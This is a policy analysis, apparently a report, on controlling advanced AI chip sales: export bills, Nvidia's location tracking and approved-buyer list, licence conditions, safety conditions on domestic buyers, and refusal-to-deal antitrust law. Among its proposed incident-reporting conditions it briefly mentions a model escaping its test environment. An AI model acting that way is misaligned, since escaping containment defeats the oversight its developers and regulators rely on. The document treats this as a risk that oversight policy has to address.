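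In July, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt called for a defence bill without the chip rules, to avoid harming the American industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). But by 12 November, the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, saw a growing consensus in Congress for limits on chip exports to China (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

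Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among the negotiators. He first signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three.

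The Chip Security Act is therefore close to becoming law, but both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but individual clauses can still be removed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have a different chip measure taken out.

### Nvidia's own scheme

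Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that "neoclouds" (young cloud companies built around AI chips) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia gave no start date for this requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company also announced a new team for national security and global intelligence.

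Fleet Intelligence combines latency with telemetry, the data servers produce about how they are running, to judge whether chips are at their authorised sites. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This is a small fraction of the chips in use. If Nvidia shipped about 5.6 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to some 2.2 million B200s, the software covers less than 5% of that quarter's output.

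Nvidia has also begun requiring neoclouds to name their customers, and say how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates them any chips, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment. Customer lists fill the biggest gap in a location check by identifying a neocloud's tenants, which a landmark server cannot do.

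Order B's provider would have to meet both demands if it bought from Nvidia. The table compares Nvidia's software requirement with the bill the House committee approved.

| | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act, March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Neoclouds outside the United States that use Nvidia's chips | Companies that send advanced AI chips abroad, whoever designed them |
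| **How they check** | Nvidia's software | Any method that Commerce accepts |
| **Who hears that a chip is missing** | Nvidia, which decides what to do next | BIS |
| **Penalty** | Nvidia can stop supplying the customer | The government can penalise the company |
| **Who can change the terms** | Nvidia, at any time | Commerce within limits, or Congress |
| **Start** | No date given | Within a year of enactment |

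Nvidia's scheme has some advantages. It can start sooner, and Nvidia's engineers can update it in weeks if smugglers find a way around it. It also threatens new neoclouds with losing their place in the queue for chips, which is one of the few threats they take seriously.

The main weakness is that Nvidia decides what to do with bad news about its own customers. If the March text had been law when Nvidia was supplying Megaspeed, BIS would have heard about any chip Nvidia could not account for, and Nvidia's view of the customer would have mattered less.

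A neocloud that dislikes Fleet Intelligence can buy from AMD or Google instead, but the bill would cover those companies' exports too. Commerce might accept Fleet Intelligence as one way to comply with the bill. Faisal reports that the software can already track processors for US government audits.

### Security holes, trust and surveillance

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review that its representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment,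 but the company's announcement less than three weeks later makes the account easy to believe.

The objection that tracking would create security holes is harder to dismiss. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and hidden access would give hackers a single point of attack. He compared them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and could obtain the keys to. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip in 1994.

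The risk of hijacking is a strong argument against kill switches, since an attacker who gained control of one might shut down thousands of data centres. It is a much weaker argument against location checks, because a chip only has to sign a number and send it back to prove its position, and need not carry out any outside command. The software that does this can still have bugs, and it needs a network connection that operators of some secure sites would rather not have. They could use inspections instead, which add no code to the chip.

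Opponents can fairly reply that a government with trusted software on every exported chip could later order an update that adds a shutdown command. The August draft would not clearly prevent this. A plain ban on kill switches would reassure buyers more, but some supporters of AI safety rules would not want one, because the Compute Pause Button that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose depends on technical controls that can stop a training run.

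Even a harmless location-checking mechanism could weaken customers' trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden tracking or shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. Buyers in other countries may wonder what else an American company can see. Supporters answer that verified chips could move more freely, and the August 2025 draft would have Commerce speed up licences for chips with the improved mechanisms. Buyers who still objected would have few alternatives, since Huawei supplied only about 3% of new AI computing power in late 2025. That may keep them buying American chips for now, but it also gives them a reason to fund other suppliers.

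Nvidia's scheme raises a bigger surveillance concern than a simple timing check does. Telemetry can show how busy a provider's machines are, and a customer list shows who is renting them. Nvidia could use both when it decides which neoclouds get scarce chips, or when it sells directly to the same customers. An independent body could reduce this risk by running the landmark servers and sending suppliers and BIS only the result of each check. The August draft calls for a "trusted" landmark server but does not specify who should run it.

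### Paying whistleblowers

Data centre staff may know things that no landmark server can detect. A technician may know that someone removed racks at night, and a sales manager may know that the tenants' parent company is in Shenzhen. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a programme at BIS to reward people who report export violations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed it, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The act is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to put in the defence bill.

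A well-known model is the whistleblower programme of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Order B's seller could face a civil penalty of more than $200 million for an illegal sale. At the same rates, an employee who exposed the sale could receive $20 million to $60 million if the government collected the full penalty.

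Rewards on this scale avoid the weakness of the drug distributors' reports, because a McKesson employee entitled to a share of the penalty would have gained from exposing an order that was profitable for the company. Whistleblowers can also expose a dishonest supplier, which is unlikely to report itself. But most tips come after the chips are gone, and a shell company may have no money left to pay a penalty. BIS would also need staff to sort the good tips from the bad.

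The bill would reward only reports of export violations. An employee who saw the developer in Order A skip a safety test would receive no reward from BIS. California's Senate Bill 53 protects some such employees from retaliation but does not pay them.

### Cluster reports under the 2023 order

The cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 are the closest the United States has come to a reporting duty aimed at safety. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information from industry for national defence. It also required developers of the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results.

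A cluster counted as large if it was in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in California's vetoed bill. About 100,000 H100s would reach that threshold.

BIS ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Companies would have reported every quarter on any large training run or cluster they planned for the next six months. BIS estimated that the rule would affect no more than 15 companies. Some critics argued that Congress had never meant the Defense Production Act for routine oversight of a civilian industry. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

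There appears to be no federal replacement. The November 2026 rule requires sellers to report certain sales to American buyers in five foreign countries, but these reports don't cover clusters in the United States. Senate Bill 53 and the EU's AI Act require AI developers to report on their models. A government could learn of a very large site from its application for a grid connection, but the application would not show how many accelerators the site held.

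Few if any clusters reached the old threshold of 10^20 operations per second in October 2023. At the rate estimated for the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia alone ships enough chips for about 56 clusters of that size every three months. Under a new rule, the government would have to raise the threshold regularly or accept many more reports, most of them about sites well behind the leading ones.

The 2023 order put the reporting duty on the cluster's owner, who knows most about it but may also have the most to hide. Suppliers' sales reports could serve as a check. Tax authorities do the same when they compare a person's tax return with what the bank reports. The US tax agency estimates that people misreport about 6% of income that someone else also reports, such as interest and dividends, and about 55% of income that nobody else reports. If the developer in Order A declared 20,000 chips while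 Nvidia and Google together reported delivering 50,000, the regulator would know to ask about the difference.

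## Conditional access: licences, approved buyers and safety conditions

Conditional access could influence how a developer uses its accelerators, which a regulator does not do just by knowing how many the developer bought. Any such scheme has to settle who sets the condition, who verifies it, when they check, and what happens after a breach. When a shop sells wine, the legislature sets a minimum age, the cashier checks it at the till, nobody checks again, and a shop that sells to children can lose its licence. These questions are harder to settle for accelerators because most of what matters for safety happens in the years after the sale.

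### Licences with conditions: the H200 rule

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused licences to send advanced accelerators to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some older chips, which must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies because it calculates about as fast as an H100, with a TPP of about 15,800. The B200's TPP is nearly twice the limit, so it does not qualify. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued in a BIS press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

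To get this review, the seller must certify that it meets a long list of conditions, several of which protect American buyers. The exports must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or use factory capacity needed to make chips for American customers. For each chip model, the total computing power sent to China must also be no more than half of what American customers have received since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send China at most 500,000.

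The Chinese customer must also describe its physical security and how it checks its own users. The seller must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and confirm that no military user will have access. If the customer rents out the chips, it must not pass on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of models trained on them to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.

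An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. It chooses a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the seller stated. BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and sellers who used it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

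An independent inspector measures the chip's speed, but the checks on the customer are much weaker, and the conditions on the chip's use rest largely on the buyer's word. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely, but it starts from the seller's account of what the customer said about itself, and American officials need Beijing's cooperation to visit a Chinese data centre. Contracts may not help either, because Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that Chinese customers may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export law applies to them.

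BIS expected the rule to bring 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application, which might be enough time to fill in a form but not to investigate a data centre. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* points out that more licensed trade means more conditions to monitor. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23% for 2026 and set aside several million dollars for chip enforcement.

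The testing condition also allows the United States to collect a tariff on these chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips that must be tested in an American laboratory first have to be imported. The United States charges a 25% tariff when they enter the country on their way to certain foreign buyers.

Oddly, the rule is more lenient towards Chinese companies that use the chips in China than towards those that use them abroad. A company in Shanghai that wants H200s for a local data centre gets a case-by-case review, but if it wants them for a subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. The conditions have been tested little in practice so far. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*, China responded to the American decision by blocking domestic sales of the chip.

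### Approving the site in advance

A government can also approve a data centre once and let sellers supply it without a new licence for each order. BIS had run a "validated end user" programme of this kind for other goods since 2007 and extended it to data centres in October 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that once a data centre had met strict initial requirements, American exporters could ship to it under a general authorisation. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the aim was to make these exports quick and reliable.

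Pre-approval would leave the reseller in Order B with much less to investigate, because US officials would examine the Malaysian provider's site and security themselves. The programme also lets them return for later visits. Approving the site makes sense because fences, guards and network security are specific to each site. These protections matter for AI safety because a thief who steals a model can remove the developer's safeguards. However, a developer using a secure site may still be careless about safety.

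The penalty for a breach is removal from the programme, but BIS can also remove a site for other reasons. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw approved status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China, without accusing either company of breaking the terms. Being able to withdraw approval this easily gives a government strong leverage over a site's owner, but it also gives the owner less reason to spend money on meeting the conditions.

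The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made approval far more valuable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that included close allies and small orders. Officials would have considered the destination, the amount of computing power and the security requirements the buyer accepted. Most countries, including Malaysia, had a quota of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Order B, at 79 million TPP, would have used a tenth of Malaysia's quota. Approved operators' chips did not count towards the quota, so a company that wanted to grow had a good reason to accept the conditions.

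The rule's conditions were mainly about theft and diversion, although its preamble quoted a White House memorandum warning that AI could cause harm "even without malicious intent" if it lacked sufficient protections. The rule's new control on model weights, for instance, aimed to ensure that companies stored the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security. It did not make chip supply depend on whether anyone had tested those models.

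BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. Many of its ideas survive in individual deals. For example, the Trump administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for chip sales to certain Middle Eastern countries, according to Morgan Lewis. Officials can tailor such terms to each buyer, but other companies cannot read them in advance as they could read a published rule.

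### Nvidia's approved-buyer list

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up its own list of approved buyers in Asia. According to The Next Web's summary, Nvidia vetted customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan more strictly and left more than half of its previous customers there off the list. Those customers can reapply if they make changes. Nvidia acted under pressure from Washington and has not published its criteria or commented publicly on the list.

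BIS clarified its rule on Chinese-owned companies on 31 May, and Nvidia had cut its customer list within about two months, which shows how fast a supplier can act. But nobody outside Nvidia knows how many of the excluded companies were fronts for smugglers and how many merely had a shareholder they could not easily explain, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate the cuts were.

The Megaspeed case shows more clearly what a private list can do. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told two House committees that Nvidia found no red flags when it took Megaspeed on in 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). Neither the company's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had raised concern. Teter later ordered the "no-sell" listing after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia check compliance at its Malaysian sites. EconoTimes' *Nvidia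 Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that investigators had asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, the month before the listing.

Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia banned sales to it in 2025, and Nvidia did not tell the government about the ban. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of Malaysian trade records, which found that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments. Bloomberg also found that the figure Nvidia gave US officials for its hardware partners' sales to Megaspeed was about 50,000 chips too low. A supplier that cannot count its partners' sales will struggle to make those partners follow its rules on who may buy.

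The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List in November 2026 (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). Companies need a licence to export controlled goods to anyone on that list, and Morgan Lewis notes that a seller can break this rule without knowing it. Nvidia had banned Megaspeed 17 months earlier, but its ban did not bind other sellers. If Nvidia had been required to report the ban, the government could at least have warned those sellers. Nvidia says it asked US officials in 2025 whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and that they said no. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

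The three arrangements answer the four questions differently:

| | H200 licence | Site pre-approval | Nvidia's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the condition** | BIS | BIS | Nvidia, under pressure from Washington |
| **Who verifies it** | A laboratory for the chip, the seller and BIS for the customer | US officials | Nvidia |
| **When they check** | Mostly before export | Before approval and on later visits | When a customer applies, and later if Nvidia asks |
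| **What follows a breach** | Penalties and refusal of future licences | Penalties and loss of approved status | No more chips from Nvidia |

### Why none of this covers Order A

The American developer in Order A could ignore the first two columns of the table. BIS's powers rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Delivering 50,000 accelerators to an American company in Texas does not fall into any of these categories.

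Export law does apply to a domestic sale if the seller knows the buyer plans to smuggle the chips out. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips to China and Hong Kong. Morrison Foerster says the network used straw buyers and warehouses in the United States to make the chips look like purchases for American customers. But such a case depends on where the chips are going, and Order A's chips are staying in Texas.

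A federal duty to make domestic sales depend on safety would therefore need a new statute, and none of the chip bills closest to passing would create that duty. *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the three that lawmakers moved to add to the defence bill in July. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in chip exports to countries such as China and, in the July version, ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to those countries for 18 months. The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Chip Security Act concerns the location of chips abroad.

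The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, does cover domestic safety. The magazine Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. These measures apply directly to developers and their systems. Chip suppliers would have little to add during a pause, though the new department could be well suited to housing a body that certified buyers afterwards.

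Without a new law, the government could attach safety conditions to the contracts, loans or land it offers, though a developer could avoid them by turning down the offer. Nvidia could also write safety conditions into its sales contracts now, since no export licence is involved.

### Three safety conditions for Order A

Suppose Congress let Nvidia deliver Order A only if the developer met three conditions:

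1. It has published a safety framework that names the dangerous abilities it tests for, the results that would make it stop training or withhold a model, and the people who decide.
2. An outside evaluator with no financial stake in the developer has tested its most capable model in the past six months.
3. It reports serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model's escape from its test environment, to a government office within 15 days.

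Nvidia's staff could check in an afternoon whether the developer's website had a safety framework that covered all the points. They could not tell whether the limits were sensible or whether the developer would respect them when a profitable model failed a test. The condition might also duplicate existing law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework if they train models with more than 10^26 operations. Order A's chips could perform that many in about 58 days at 40% utilisation. Nvidia would add a faster penalty, because a developer without a framework would get no chips.

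For the outside evaluation, Nvidia would only have to confirm that a certificate was genuine. The H200 rule's terms for laboratories would be a good starting point, since they exclude anyone with a stake in the sale and let the government remove a bad tester. But the laboratory tests the chip that the seller is about to ship, while the evaluator can only test an old model, because the model that the new chips will train does not exist yet. A new developer may have no model to test.

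Staged delivery would help with the timing. Nvidia could send the 50,000 chips in five lots of 10,000, two months apart, and ask for an up-to-date certificate before each one. A developer that neglected its tests would then lose part of the order. This would be better at catching a year of neglect than at stopping one dangerous run, because a developer could complete a run of 10^25 operations on the first lot alone in about 29 days, a month before the second was due.

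Incident reporting is the hardest of the three to verify at the point of sale, because Nvidia would have only the developer's promise and any record of past fines for late reports. After the sale, Nvidia could not tell whether a year without reports meant that there had been no incidents or that the developer had hidden them. An employee or a cloud provider would be more likely to know. The reports should go to a government office rather than to Nvidia, because they would reveal the developer's weaknesses and Nvidia also supplies the developer's competitors.

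### Refusing the sale or putting on pressure later

If Nvidia refuses Order A before delivery, the developer gets none of the 50,000 chips and must look for another supplier. Once the chips are in Texas, Nvidia can only withhold things that make them more useful, such as technical support, software updates, spare parts and later orders.

Prices in China cast doubt on Jensen Huang's argument that smuggled data centres are a dead end because nobody will service, update or support them. The Next Web reports that servers with Nvidia's B300 chips were selling there for around $1 million, close to double the American list price. Scarcity explains the premium, but buyers would hardly pay it if servers soon became useless without official support.

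Withholding spare parts would work slowly. Meta's published account of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s implies that faults affected about 9% of the chips a year. At that rate, even if every fault destroyed a chip and Nvidia replaced none, Order A's developer would still have about 45,500 of its 50,000 chips after a year. A dangerous training run could finish long before then.

Withholding software could make matters worse. The developer could keep training with the version it already had, but without security fixes its models would become easier to steal. A supplier that wanted to punish unsafe conduct without adding to the danger would have to keep supplying those fixes.

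Nvidia's strongest form of pressure on a developer is the threat to refuse later orders, but that threat is weaker if the developer can buy Google's TPUs instead or is too large a customer for Nvidia to give up.

Export law gives suppliers another reason to withdraw support. General Prohibition 10 forbids companies to sell, finance, store or service a chip if they know that someone has broken export law in connection with it. The government has enforced this leniently. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS has said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules need not stop using or servicing their chips because of recent guidance, at least until further notice. The Commerce Department has also let Nvidia send parts and replacement components to Megaspeed since the ban. No similar law would require Nvidia to stop servicing Order A's chips if the developer skipped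 a safety test.

A contract could fill part of this gap. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators and cloud companies to include audit rights, grounds for suspending or ending the service, and a duty to cooperate with inspections in their contracts. These terms suit a cloud provider, which can switch off a customer's access. Nvidia could claim damages from a buyer that broke the terms, but it could not easily take back chips it no longer owned. Leasing the chips would give Nvidia more power, but it would also make the company something close to a cloud provider.

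A supplier also has to know about a problem before it can respond. Asked about tracking chips after a sale, Teter compared them to Toyota pickup trucks that had ended up with the Islamist group ISIS, and said the chips had no inherent tracking mechanism. That is fair for most chips already sold. But two days before the interview, Nvidia had announced that overseas neoclouds must run its location software, so it evidently expects to know more about its customers in future.

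### Should a private company decide who builds advanced AI?

A chip supplier that made supply depend on safety would have some say over who can build advanced AI. The best argument for such a condition is that suppliers already have this power. When chips are scarce, Nvidia has to choose whose orders to fill first, and it can consider price, loyalty or the size of the customer. Considering safety as well might improve how it uses that power. Nvidia can also act immediately, while Congress might take years to pass a statute. Companies are generally free to choose their customers, although antitrust law sets some limits for dominant ones.

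Nvidia has a financial interest in which customers meet a safety condition. It has guaranteed part of the lease and power payments for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. If OpenAI failed a condition, refusing to supply it could leave Nvidia responsible for some of those payments. If one of OpenAI's rivals failed the same condition, a refusal would lose Nvidia a sale but might help OpenAI. Even if Nvidia acted scrupulously, it would find it hard to persuade the rival that the guarantee had played no part in the decision. A less scrupulous supplier could use safety as a pretext for favouring some customers over others.

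Accountability is a further problem. A company that Nvidia leaves off its list does not know which test it failed, and can only ask Nvidia to reconsider. If officials privately pressed Nvidia to exclude it, there may be no government decision for it to challenge. BIS issued the H200 rule without first asking for public comment, which the 2018 act allows, but it did publish the conditions, and voters can hold an administration responsible for them. Accountability matters more for Order A than for a suspected smuggler, because there is no public standard yet for how safe an AI developer has to be. If Nvidia set one, its compliance department would in effect be setting US AI policy.

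Supporters can reply that a public body, not Nvidia, would make the decision by issuing a certificate. The certificate would show how much computing power the developer may buy and when the approval expires. Nvidia would check it in an official register before each delivery. To keep Nvidia's own preferences out of the decision, the law could forbid it to refuse a certified buyer on safety grounds.

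American law already requires companies that sell radioactive materials to verify that the buyer's licence covers the type, form and quantity ordered. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tested the system with a fake company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave the company a licence in 28 days. The investigators then altered the licence to remove its quantity limit, and two suppliers agreed to sell them more than the real licence allowed. The regulator had not vetted the company closely enough, and the suppliers relied on the document they were shown. Suppliers could detect altered licences by checking an official register, but this would not stop the regulator from licensing a fake company.

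A certificate would answer most of the objections to Nvidia's private power and let a regulator act before a large cluster existed. It would not affect chips that developers already owned, but that gap would shrink fairly quickly because the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every nine months. If growth continued at that rate and every supplier had to check for a certificate, chips sold under the new condition would make up about half of all capacity nine months after the condition took effect.

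## Essential-facilities law and the duty to sell

A certificate scheme would require Nvidia to turn some buyers away. Competition law occasionally requires a dominant company to do the opposite and deal with someone it would rather refuse. The best-known American version is the essential-facilities doctrine, which applies when a monopolist controls something that its rivals need and can't practically build themselves, such as the only bridge into a city. Advanced accelerators seem similar, so the doctrine is a natural place to look for a legal basis for regulating their suppliers.

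### How American courts came to order access

American companies are normally free to choose their customers. In a 1919 case about the soap maker Colgate, the Supreme Court confirmed that they have this right "[i]n the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly", as quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice. Claims that a single monopolist must deal with a rival therefore rely on section 2 of the Sherman Act, which makes it illegal to monopolise a market.

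Lawyers usually trace the essential-facilities doctrine to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). About two dozen railways met at St. Louis, and a group of them had bought the city's railway bridges, ferry and terminals, so no other railway could cross the Mississippi there without the group's consent. The Supreme Court recognised that a shared terminal was useful and let the group keep it, on condition that it admit other railways on just and reasonable terms and serve those that did not join on equal terms with its members.

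In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), a single company controlled the long-distance lines that towns needed to get electricity. Otter Tail sold electricity in hundreds of small towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to run their own local networks, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they had bought elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that Otter Tail had illegally used its control of the lines to protect its local monopolies. A federal agency had some authority to order connections, but this did not exempt the company from antitrust law, because the refusal was its own business decision.

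The usual test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983). MCI had permission to run a long-distance telephone service over microwave towers, but its calls had to travel the last few miles over local wires that AT&T controlled. AT&T refused the connections that MCI needed for some of its services. A court ordered AT&T to provide them, and when a higher court lifted that order in April 1974, AT&T disconnected MCI's customers at 24 hours' notice. A jury awarded MCI $600 million, which the trial judge tripled, as antitrust law requires. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that the refusal was illegal. It listed four elements that a plaintiff has to prove:

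1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

AT&T met all four conditions. MCI would have had to lay millions of miles of cable to replace the local network, and regulators would not have authorised such wasteful duplication. AT&T could have made the connections and showed no legitimate technical or business reason for refusing.

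The U.S. Supreme Court did not rely on the essential-facilities doctrine in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), its leading case on refusing to deal with a rival. One company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint six-day ticket and divided the revenue according to how many skiers used each mountain. In 1978 the larger company offered Highlands a fixed 12.5%, well below its usual share, and ended the joint ticket when Highlands declined. It would not sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the local market fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. The Court upheld damages of $7.5 million because the jury could reasonably conclude that the larger company had given up sales to weaken a rival, without a valid business reason.

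Essential-facilities claims have been much harder to win since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* in 2004. A 1996 law required Verizon to share its New York telephone network with competitors, but in late 1999 Verizon failed to fill many of their orders. Regulators made it pay $3 million to the U.S. Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act.

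The court rejected the claim. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that forcing a company to share the source of its advantage may discourage both the company and its rivals from investing, and that it requires judges to act as planners, setting prices and quantities. He placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of what the law forbids. Unlike the ski company, Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, and it did not sell the parts of the network they wanted to anyone else. The court had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine, and it declined to recognise or reject it in this case because the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access.

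Lower courts have narrowed the law further. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* sets out three conditions that a federal court applied in *FTC v. Facebook*. The monopolist must have previously dealt with the rival voluntarily, must already sell the product to similar customers, and must have given up short-term profit for an anticompetitive end. The court added that a predatory motive must be the "only conceivable rationale" for the sacrifice, so almost any plausible business reason will defeat the claim.

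### The European cases and the security defence

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, which can include refusing to supply. In *Bronner* (1998), Bronner, a small Austrian newspaper publisher, wanted a much larger one, Mediaprint, to deliver its paper through the country's only nationwide home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if the service is indispensable to the company requesting it, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from that company, and there is no objective justification. Home delivery was not indispensable to Bronner, which could still sell its paper by post and in shops. Bronner couldn't afford its own delivery network, but it had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a newspaper as big as Mediaprint's.

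Nvidia would have a good defence under *Bronner*, since Google and AMD have shown that a large enough company can build an alternative to its chips. *Microsoft* (2007) is less favourable to dominant companies. The European Commission had ordered Microsoft to give makers of rival server software the technical information they needed to work smoothly with Windows. Microsoft argued that the order would take away its intellectual property and its incentive to innovate. The EU's second-highest court found that argument too vague and upheld the order. The Commission had to show only that effective competition was at risk, not that Microsoft would eliminate every rival.

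The Court of Justice eased the test for digital platforms in February 2025. The case concerned JuicePass, an app from the Italian energy company Enel for finding and reserving charging points for electric cars. Enel wanted drivers to be able to use it on their dashboards through Google's Android Auto. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), Google told Enel in September 2018 that it supported only media and messaging apps from outside developers. When Enel pressed its request in December, Google instead cited security and the cost of building a new template, the software that lets a category of apps work with Android Auto. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million in 2021.

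Castillo de la Torre (2025), a Commission lawyer, reports in *Android Auto (C-233/23)* that the Italian authority had tried to satisfy *Bronner* by arguing that drivers had no other safe and convenient way to use such an app on the road. The Court of Justice decided that the authority did not have to satisfy that test. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), explains that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company built the platform partly for outsiders and access makes their app more attractive. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, fits that description fairly well. But the ruling is about making two pieces of software work together, and it does not extend to selling someone 50,000 chips.

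Under the ruling, Google could refuse if no template existed for that kind of app and building one was technically impossible or would compromise the security or integrity of Android Auto. Otherwise it had to build the template within a reasonable time, and could charge for it. Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM's Decision* reports that Italy's highest administrative court applied this test in October 2025 and found no objective justification for the refusal, even allowing for the time Google needed. The court told the authority to recalculate the fine but upheld the rest of the decision. A dominant company that refuses access on security grounds therefore has to show how access would compromise security.

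The Android Auto defence also concerns the security of the platform itself, which an unsafe AI developer may not threaten. If a customer tried to hack Nvidia's software-update servers, Nvidia could reasonably claim a risk to its platform. But a developer that trains a dangerous model endangers other people without damaging the chips or CUDA.

An older European case, *Hilti* (1991), deals with danger to others. Hilti, which dominated the market for nail guns and their supplies, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails. It argued that those nails were unsafe in its guns, but it had not asked the British authorities to act. The court answered that British law already dealt with dangerous products, and that it was not a dominant company's place to drive them off the market on its own initiative.

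### Nvidia and the four elements

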